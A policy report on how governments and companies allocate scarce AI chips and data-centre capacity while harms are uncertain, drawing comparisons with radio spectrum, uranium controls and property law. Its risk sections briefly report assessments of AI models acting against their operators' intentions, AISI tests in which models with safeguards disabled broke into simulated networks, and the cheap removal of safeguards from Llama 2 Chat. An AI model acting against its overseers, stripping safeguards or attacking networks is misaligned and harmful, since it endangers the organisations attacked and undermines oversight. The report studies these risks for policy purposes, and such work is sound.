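# Allocating scarce computing capacity before its risks are understood

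## What is being allocated and what is not known about it

In the AI industry, "compute" means the specialised chips used for artificial intelligence, the data centres that house them, and time on both. In 2026 people want to use more compute than there is, so it has to be allocated, which means deciding who may use how much of it and for what. Governments allocate compute when they license chip exports, award researchers time on public machines or approve a new data centre. Companies do so when a chip maker chooses which orders to fill first or a cloud provider (a firm that rents out machines over the internet) chooses its customers.

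The people who allocate compute do not know which uses will prove harmful. The same chips can help design a drug or break into a company's network, and hardware that runs a harmless model may run a far more capable one a year later. A grant that looks sensible when an official signs it may later look reckless or needlessly small. States have been in a similar position before, most notably with radio, when they assigned frequencies for decades while engineers were still learning how transmitters interfere with one another. The parallel is imperfect because private companies own the chips and chips wear out, but the radio record is long and covers many grants from issue to revision.

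### Chips, data centres and models

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Its H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, is still the standard against which other chips are compared. A data centre holds thousands of such chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that one chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

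A model is essentially a very large table of numbers and a program that applies them to an input. Training finds these numbers. Software shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks across thousands of chips. Running the model, or inference, uses these numbers, without changing them, to answer a request. Models read and write text in chunks called tokens, so companies measure their use in tokens. Training and inference use the same kinds of chip. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

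Computing capacity is measured in several units. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single multiplication or addition, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A GPU-hour, the usual unit for renting or granting time, is one chip used for one hour. Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

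### A shortage at three levels

Capacity changes hands when manufacturers sell chips, when chip owners rent out or grant time on them, and when AI companies sell the use of finished models. Access at one level depends only loosely on access at the others. A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, and one that cannot rent them may still be able to pay to use a model. In 2026 capacity was short at all three levels.

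The supply chain for chips is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that by spring 2026 the three memory makers had sold most of that year's output and TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity. A new factory takes two to three years to build. The article also reported that five large technology companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion a year, while about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers had raised theirs by only half. If these investment plans hold,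 the shortage will outlast 2026.

Rental prices show the shortage most directly. In April 2026 an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then among its most advanced, cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to an index cited in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had by then raised prices by more than 20% and begun asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one. Later in the year the price of an H100 on a one-year contract was 60% higher than twelve months earlier, and cloud providers often wanted as much as 30% of a multiyear contract up front, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The H100 was four years old, and hardware of that age ordinarily gets cheaper to rent.

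For customers paying to use AI models, the shortage meant usage limits and outages. In late March, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, capped the number of tokens users could consume during weekday peak hours. On April 20, the software platform GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions to its programming assistant.

Electricity and land also limit computing capacity, since chips can't be used without a grid connection. The chief executive of Vultr, a cloud company, said in April that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025.

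Some of the apparent demand for computing capacity may be hoarding. Companies unsure of future supply have signed contracts for more than they need, and some start-ups have had to resell capacity after their forecasts proved wrong. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Even so, supply in 2026 falls short of demand.

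### Who owns compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the latest estimates from Epoch AI. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Ownership says little about use. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the machines they depend on and rent from the hyperscalers and others, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory draw on fleets that their parent companies also use for advertising, search and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's estimates of what the main developers used in December 2025 carry wide margins:

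| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A good deal of it is used to rank posts and advertisements. The ownership figures also leave out chips smuggled into China, which amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Governments therefore cannot say even to within a factor of five how much compute has escaped their controls, let alone what it is used for.

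### Three kinds of ignorance about harm

Nobody has a complete list of the dangerous uses. Developers list the ones they suspect, but these lists include only what somebody has thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models that act against their operators' intentions ("misalignment") and AI that automates research and development, and Anthropic also keeps a threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Many of the listed uses also resemble harmless ones. A search for flaws in a program looks much the same whether the searcher means to repair them or exploit them, and a provider that rents out bare chips may not see the search at all.

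It is also unclear how much compute a dangerous use requires. Even for a use that everyone agrees is dangerous, such as an automated break-in, the amount depends on the model, the software tools around it and how long the operator lets it try. Two models given the same running compute can pose quite different levels of danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. AISI found that Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

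The evidence is thinnest on how likely and how severe actual harm would be, which depends on who gets access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. The main claims in Anthropic's report come with verbal grades such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". An official cannot do much arithmetic with these grades when weighing a refused grant against an averted disaster.

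Progress on one of these questions may not help with the others. A laboratory can establish exactly how much compute a break-in requires and still have no idea how many people will attempt one. The distinction matters for policy because regulators need to know which purposes are dangerous to write useful rules about purpose, and how much compute is dangerous to set a useful limit.

### Training-compute thresholds

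Several laws nonetheless use an amount of compute as a threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any used for later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

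A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak at 16-bit precision. Then

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 7 million GPU-hours.

Ten thousand such chips would reach the European threshold in about 29 days. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would pass the Californian threshold in under two days if its owner could use all of it for one training run.

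Such thresholds are practical because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. Compute use can also be checked against invoices and electricity bills, and bigger runs have generally produced more capable models. European legislators also treated the number as provisional. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission may designate models below the threshold or change it.

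The weakness is that the relation between compute and ability keeps shifting. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the price of answering 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The decline is about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and slows to 4.7-fold after two years, so it is fastest at the frontier of ability, where regulators are most likely to have set their thresholds.

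The exact figure is uncertain, partly because estimates vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Prices also include profit margins and subsidies, and a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article objected that loss-making AI companies may be selling below cost. But better hardware explains only a small part of the fall. The computation that chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, which is growth of 1.3-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.3 leaves a factor of about ten, which must come from models that need less computation per answer, better use of the chips and thinner margins. If even half of that factor is real efficiency, a ceiling set in GPU-hours allows five times as much work of a given quality after one year and 25 times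 as much after two.

Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, while the statutory thresholds count the compute used to train them, so the link between the two is indirect. When a small model matches the score of an older large one, its developer has presumably also trained it with less compute, so an ability once found only in models above the threshold can appear in a model below it. The thresholds also leave out the compute a customer uses to run the finished model, though longer runs can get further into an attack. The amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can support also changes. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

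Compute is still a useful measure for identifying the few developers whose models deserve a closer look. But it cannot show whether a particular model is dangerous, and a fixed threshold goes out of date within a year or two.

### How far risk assessment has come

If quantity is a poor guide, the alternative is to examine the models themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026).

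In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on that second rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or training for good behaviour. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was light and rested solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reasoning still matters for allocation, because if risk is low due to models being weak, using more compute to train stronger models reduces that protection.

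A further review in November still left doubt, despite much more access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That judgement came nearly four months after mid-July, and at its current pace new chip capacity grows by about a third in that time.

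AISI's work on cyberattacks is more concrete. On December 1, 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, a test network that simulates a fictional research company's systems and took five months to build. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate path for an attacker to find. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

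At April's rental rate for a Blackwell chip, $168 pays for about 41 GPU-hours. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the price of tokens is not the same as the cost of the chips behind them. The European training threshold corresponds to some 7 million GPU-hours. No limit on chip sales or cluster size could be tight enough to stop somebody from assembling 41 GPU-hours, so control over the model itself is the more plausible safeguard. That control may not last either, because AISI expects that models with comparable abilities and downloadable weights (the table of numbers that anyone with suitable chips can then run) may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

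The test shows that these models can do original offensive research cheaply, but it is much less clear how often real attacks would occur or how much damage they would do. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection but had no human defenders, cloud services or real users, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. However, AISI regards the scores as a minimum, since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

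According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. If specialists who build the tests can misjudge the pace of progress by that much, an agency that bases a multi-year quota on its own forecast should expect to be wrong too.

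### Terms from radio

Radio signals travel as waves. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes each second, measured in hertz, and a band is a range of neighbouring frequencies. Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area at the same time can drown each other out, which is called interference. International rules call interference harmful only when it endangers a safety service, such as aircraft navigation, or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts another service operating within the rules. A licence is a government's permission to transmit, usually on conditions such as a maximum power, a location and an expiry date.

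Radio law divides what people ordinarily call allocation into two steps. The first, also called allocation, reserves a band for a type of service. Governments do this jointly through a treaty table maintained by the International Telecommunication Union, and each then draws up a national table. The second step, assignment, gives a particular user the right to transmit on a particular frequency. In the United States, for example, the band from 88 to 108 megahertz is allocated to FM broadcasting, and the Federal Communications Commission assigns 98.1 megahertz in a given city to one station. A regulator can take that frequency away from the station and give it to another broadcaster without changing the allocation. To use the band for mobile phones instead, it would have to change the table and deal with every station in the band.

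## How chips and data centres differ from radio spectrum

When a regulator takes 98.1 megahertz from one broadcaster and gives it to another, the second gets everything the first had. Chips differ from frequencies in that they age, factories keep making more of them, and somebody already owns them. These differences determine which lessons from radio apply to compute, and a few of them make compute easier to control than spectrum.

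| Property | Radio spectrum | Chips and computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Only where signals meet at the same frequency, time and place | Hour by hour, wherever the users are |
| Excludability | By law, since anyone with a transmitter can trespass | Physical, since whoever holds a chip can unplug it |
| Wear | None | Chips age, and newer ones overtake them |
| Growth of supply | No new frequencies, though engineers fit more traffic into old ones | Computing power of chips sold doubles about every nine months |
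| Mobility | Rights apply to a fixed area | Owners can ship chips, and users can reach them from abroad |
| Owner | Under US law, users hold licences without ownership | Mostly private companies |
| Divisibility | By frequency, place and time | By chip and by hour, but big training runs need many linked chips at once |
| Where the harm arises | At a receiver, usually another radio user's | Wherever somebody uses the output, mostly among third parties |

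### When one use crowds out another

A radio transmission does not use up the frequency it is sent on. *The Invisible Infrastructure*, a briefing from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that frequencies are scarce only where signals interfere. Stations in distant cities can all use 98.1 megahertz without interfering with one another.

Even where signals do collide, the damage is a matter of degree. The American mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a channel can carry at most

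C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the width of the channel in hertz and S/N is the strength of the wanted signal divided by that of the noise. Take a channel 20 megahertz wide with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise. Its limit is 20 million × log₂(16), or 80 million bits a second. Now suppose that a neighbour starts transmitting and the unwanted signal, which acts here as extra noise, pushes the ratio down to 3. The limit falls to 20 million × log₂(4), or 40 million bits a second. The first user has lost half the channel's capacity and gets all of it back when the neighbour stops. Five times the transmitting power would also restore it, at the neighbour's expense.

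Chips are rival in a simpler way than radio spectrum. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that while one person is using that capacity, nobody else can. Two radio users can often share a frequency by operating in different towns, but distance doesn't free up capacity on a chip, so a second user needs another one.

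Radio spectrum and computing capacity can both be divided, with limits. Regulators separate radio users by frequency, area, time of day or a combination of these, although a very narrow channel carries too little data for many services. One chip running for six weeks and 1,000 chips running for an hour both count as about 1,000 GPU-hours, but they are very different for training. A training run at the European threshold, about a month's work for 10,000 H100s, would take a user with 100 of them almost eight years. An agency worried about large training runs therefore has to monitor how many linked chips a user holds at once as well as the total hours. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) suggests that manufacturers could limit this number in hardware by making chips that form fast connections to only a few others. No such chips existed when it was written.

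### What a year of idleness costs

Suppose an agency holds 1,000 Blackwell chips and leaves them switched off for a year while it works out which uses are safe. The lost time is

1,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million GPU-hours.

The lost time is worth about $35.7 million at the April 2026 rate of $4.08 an hour, which The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* takes from the Ornn Compute Price Index. That time would have been more than enough for a training run at the European threshold.

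The loss in dollars depends heavily on the month. At the rate two months earlier, $2.75, it would be $24.1 million. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median posted price of $5.45 in November for chips released since 2024, a group that includes a gaming card as well as Blackwell data-centre chips. At that price, the loss would be $47.7 million. All three figures assume that the agency could have rented out every hour, and they ignore the electricity it saves by keeping the machines off.

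The chips also lose value over the year. New Blackwell Ultra chips, a later version, had a median asking price of $68,035 each in Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*, so 1,000 of them would cost about $68 million. Spreading that evenly over six years gives depreciation of $11.3 million a year, whether the chips run or not. Rent normally pays for this depreciation, so it shouldn't be added to the missing rent as a separate loss. But if the agency took six years to decide, it would have little of value left to hand out.

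A regulator who leaves a band idle for a year also gives up that year's service, and ICLE's briefing treats such delays as a real cost because they postpone investment and revenue. But the band itself loses no capacity. After six years of delay the regulator could still assign all of it, and by then engineers would probably have found ways to send more data over it.

How fast chips lose value is disputed. Large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of how long some of its servers last from six years to five, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices Resale Trends*. The blog post *Depreciation* (2025) argues that such schedules can be far too long. It compares them with those in Bitcoin mining, where companies wrote off machines over five years even though more efficient models made them uneconomic after an estimated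 16 months.

In 2026, however, H100 rents rose by 35% between January and the autumn, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, and rents for every model in the sample were 9% to 143% higher than steady depreciation over six years would imply. Before late 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

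These figures show how strong demand was, but they don't show that chips have stopped ageing. Sarı's oldest group of chips fell from a median of $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, even during the shortage. A public body that stockpiled chips at the start of 2026 would have been lucky with its timing, and it would be unwise to count on the same luck in a year when supply catches up.

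As the supply of computing capacity grows, users who already hold some lose share unless they expand as fast. A higher price for radio licences cannot create more frequencies, so a newcomer must displace somebody, share a band, or wait for better equipment. Higher chip prices do lead to more chips, once manufacturers have built the factories. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a company that holds a tenth of the total and adds nothing will have less than 4% a year later. If a government can influence where new chips go, it could therefore reduce the share of a company it regrets supplying without taking any chips back, which a radio regulator cannot do with frequencies.

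### Who can shut a user out

Keeping unauthorised users off the radio spectrum depends on law enforcement, because a pirate broadcaster needs only a transmitter and officials must find it and stop it. Access to computing capacity can be physically blocked. A user must either possess the chips or rent them from someone who does, and Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses the chips can cut the network or power supply. An operator that discovers hackers on its machines can cut them off in the same way.

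In this respect compute is easier to control than radio, but private organisations hold that control at first, and it is often divided among several of them. For example, an investment fund might own a cluster of chips and keep them in a property company's building, where a cloud company runs them for a laboratory abroad. The fund can sell the chips or, once its contracts allow, move them. The property company controls access to the building and the power supply. Only the cloud company can open and close accounts, and only the laboratory decides what to compute. In practice one firm often fills several of these roles, as the hyperscalers do when they rent out their own machines. A customer may also resell computing time to others.

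A radio licence names a holder who is responsible for the transmission. No single party has that role for compute, so officials have to match each condition to a party that can fulfil it. A rule about where chips may go is useless if it binds only the laboratory, and the fund cannot keep a promise about what the laboratory trains. The cloud company is the natural party to bind with rules about customers, but it can see only part of what they do. Heim and colleagues explain that data-centre operators can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type, when, and with how much internet traffic. Operators can often tell training from inference this way, because a cluster that serves users needs a constant flow of traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. They cannot tell from this information what the work is for.

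Chips can also cross borders, legally or illegally. A chip works wherever there is power and cooling, whereas a radio licence for one city is worthless in another country. Customers can also rent computing time on a chip in another country without moving it. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) cites a Reuters item from June, based on reporting by the Financial Times, that banned Nvidia chips had doubled in price on China's black market. The price suggests that export controls make chips scarcer there, but the existence of the market shows that the controls don't fully exclude buyers, even from a physical good.

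### Where the harm arises

Harmful radio interference depends largely on a transmitter's power, frequency and location. A licence can specify all three, and an inspector can measure them without examining the content of the broadcast, which does not affect the interference. The interference usually harms another authorised user, whose equipment registers the fault and who can complain to a regulator.

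Radio interference is more complicated than this suggests. ICLE's briefing notes that a poorly designed receiver or inadequate filtering may be the cause, so a regulator must sometimes decide which side should pay for a fix. Some interference also puts outsiders at risk, for example by threatening air travel. Although instruments can measure interference, regulators still have to forecast it, and ICLE complains that they block useful services because of highly improbable worst-case scenarios. Other users of a band may reasonably prefer that caution.

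The harm from computing depends on what somebody computes and what they do with the result. No meter on the building can show whether a data centre is running a drug-discovery project or an attack on a company's network. The likely victims, such as that company, have no connection to the data centre and may never learn which machines the attacker used. A regulator who copied the form of a radio licence could specify exact quantities of computing capacity without specifying which uses are dangerous.

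Radio interference stops when the transmitter is switched off. If a government withdraws chips from a laboratory that has already trained a dangerous model, it prevents the next training run, but the laboratory still has the model and can run it on other hardware or pass on copies. Timing therefore matters more for decisions about compute than for those about radio, where a late correction can still restore the band to its earlier state.

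### Licences and property

American radio law was written so that the government could take frequencies back. *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), a section of the U.S. Code, provides for the use of channels, "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods, and a licence creates no right beyond its own terms. The wording goes back to the *Radio Act of 1927*. A later section of the Code requires applicants to waive any claim to a frequency based on past use. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to distribute licences, frequencies, hours of operation and power fairly among states and communities. No American agency has a comparable mandate over the stock of chips.

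In 1940 the Supreme Court read the statute to mean that nobody acquires "anything in the nature of a property right" through a licence. Several appeals courts have since relied on that reading, sometimes to reject claims for compensation. The law is not completely settled, because the Federal Circuit's *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026) leaves open whether a licence can count as property against agencies other than the FCC.

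Chips are ordinary private property, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes property for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal marketing scheme required growers to set aside part of their crop for a government reserve, and a family of growers challenged it after officials fined them the market value of the raisins they owed, plus civil penalties. The Court held that the government owes compensation for taking movable goods just as it does for land. It also held that the government cannot make growers give up raisins without payment as a condition of selling the rest across state lines, according to SCOTUSblog (2015).

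By the same reasoning, a government that seized 1,000 new Blackwell Ultra chips might owe around $68 million at the asking prices above, or about $41 million for 1,000 chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Used chips would be valued at their market price on the day. The second holding may matter more for policy. A rule that let chip makers sell within the country only if they gave a tenth of their output to a public reserve for free would closely resemble the raisin scheme.

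Governments have other ways to influence private chips. They can limit what owners do with their property, which does not automatically require compensation. They can also buy or rent chips at the market price, or use priority orders, which require a supplier to serve certain buyers first. But none of these gives them the power the FCC has over a band of spectrum to let a right expire and give it to someone else. To get that power over compute, a government has to own the machines or attach an end date to something the chip owner needs from it.

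### Grid connections and building permits

The fixed parts of a data centre are much more like spectrum than the movable parts are. A grid connection, for example, is a right to draw up to a certain amount of power at a particular place. Drawing power does not use up that right, and leaving it unused for a year barely changes it. Two data centres that depend on the same substation compete for its capacity, but two on separate grids do not, much as radio stations in distant cities do not interfere with each other.

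ICLE's briefing distinguishes technical scarcity in radio, which comes from physical limits such as the Shannon limit on channel capacity, from legal scarcity, which comes from the number of licences that officials issue. Data-centre sites face both kinds, since wires and substations limit how much power can reach a place, and a planning authority may refuse permission even where there is spare power.

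The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes how far such refusals might go. In April 2026, legislators in Maine voted to ban the construction of data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. An eight-chip H100 system draws about 10.2 kilowatts, according to the specification cited by Sastry and colleagues, so 20 megawatts would supply about 15,700 of these chips, ignoring cooling. The Maine bill would in effect have capped the size of a cluster on any one site, although it did not mention chips. It would not have stopped a company from building in the next state or a Maine resident from renting computing time there.

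Permits and connections also outlast the machines. If a company replaces its chips every five or six years, the same building will house several generations, and each will probably do more computing with the same power. The permit resembles a radio band whose capacity rises as engineers improve the equipment. If an official approves 20 megawatts in 2026 because that year's chips seem manageable, the approval also covers whatever computing 20 megawatts will support in 2036, unless the permit includes a review date.

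Unlike spectrum, the electricity supply can be expanded. Utilities can build new lines and power stations, though slowly, and a company can sometimes generate its own power. The data centre and its equipment are also private property. But the owner needs permission from a public authority or utility to build and connect, so it is better to attach radio-style conditions to that permission than to the chip itself.

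### How governable compute is, and the comparison with uranium

The best-known case for controlling AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI, namely data, algorithms and skilled people. By their own judgement, compute alone rates "high" on all four properties that make an ingredient easy to govern:

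- It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in a large building that needs permits.
- It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections.
- A few companies control its supply chain, which the group thinks strengthens the other three properties.

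Radio spectrum is harder to control than compute in most respects. A transmitter can be detected whenever it operates, and its power is easy to measure, but keeping unauthorised users off the air takes constant policing, and the equipment is cheap and widely made. Governments have nevertheless managed spectrum for a century. They had one advantage, which was that the quantity they measured was closely linked to the harm they wanted to prevent. The case for controlling compute is weakest on this point, because the amount of computing someone uses is less closely linked to the harm it might cause.

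Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. Satellite pictures can reveal a data centre but not which models run inside it, and some sites may be underground or hidden in other industrial buildings. Besides the gains in efficiency that undermine any fixed threshold, they point out that training may become easier to spread over several small sites. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as a model like GPT-4. Safeguards can be cheap to remove, too. Researchers stripped them from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, using just $200 and one GPU.

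They reply that efficiency matters less at the frontier. The compute needed to match last year's best model falls, but the compute needed to build this year's best model rises, so a few large developers will stay ahead and remain visible for as long as bigger training runs keep producing better models. This is a good argument if the main danger comes from whichever model is strongest. It fails for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as the automated break-ins in AISI's December tests, because each year more people can reach that level with less hardware.

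The researchers also compare compute with uranium, which has historically been controlled more strictly than radio. Uranium ore is made into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into material for power stations or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Similarly, factories make chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of ability. Each chain needs expensive facilities and leads to both useful and dangerous products. Governments track nuclear material through export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the researchers suggest that similar records could be used to track chips from the factory to the data centre.

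As they acknowledge, the chip is in the wrong place in this analogy. Data passes through the process, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that does the enriching, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This version is more useful because a cluster has an equivalent of the "breakout time" that nuclear inspectors care about, the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about three days to reach the European training threshold. The analogy is weaker as a measure of danger, since a bomb needs a known quantity of uranium and nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

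Chips would be easier to track than nuclear goods in one respect, because some steps in their production depend on a single company. Each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are harder to track in other ways, since they give off no radiation for border guards to detect and have far more legitimate uses than highly enriched uranium. The system of nuclear controls took decades to develop, largely in response to crises, and it did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

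The most important difference is the effect of leaked information. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. But someone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, the stage that controls on large clusters are meant to catch.

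## How much to release while the harm is unknown

An official with 1,000 AI chips to allocate can release them all today, hold them back until the evidence improves, or release a few and watch what happens. The best choice depends mostly on how hard a mistake would be to undo, and on whether the official could discover harm by testing and waiting or only by letting people use the chips.

### Collingridge's dilemma

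David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

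Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, including his remedies. Collingridge looked for decisions that would cost little if they turned out to be wrong, and he called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones.

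Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. A large data centre shows all four signs. By his standards, an agency that is unsure about harm should rent out computing time on short contracts before it approves a new site. It would give up some capability for that flexibility, because small scattered clusters cannot easily do the work of 10,000 linked chips.

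Deciding how much to release while the harm is unknown is less difficult for compute than for a dam, because officials release computing capacity in stages. Each export licence or cloud contract is a separate decision, and the evidence may have improved since the last one.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have formalized part of this reasoning. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness before knowing how much future generations will value it. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after building on it. They showed that a planner should therefore add an amount, which they called quasi-option value, to the value of preservation, because new information helps only someone who still has a choice. Claude Henry published a similar result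 the same year.

The argument for waiting holds even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes. It does require a real prospect of better evidence, because waiting adds nothing without it.

The original results cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly. Deciding how many chips to release is a choice of degree, for which the case for caution is less general. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

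Releasing compute and withholding it both have permanent effects. Withheld GPU-hours sit idle and can't be recovered, but that loss is limited and easy to price. If someone uses released compute to train a model that then leaks, the damage has no obvious limit.

### Limiting the quantity or setting a price

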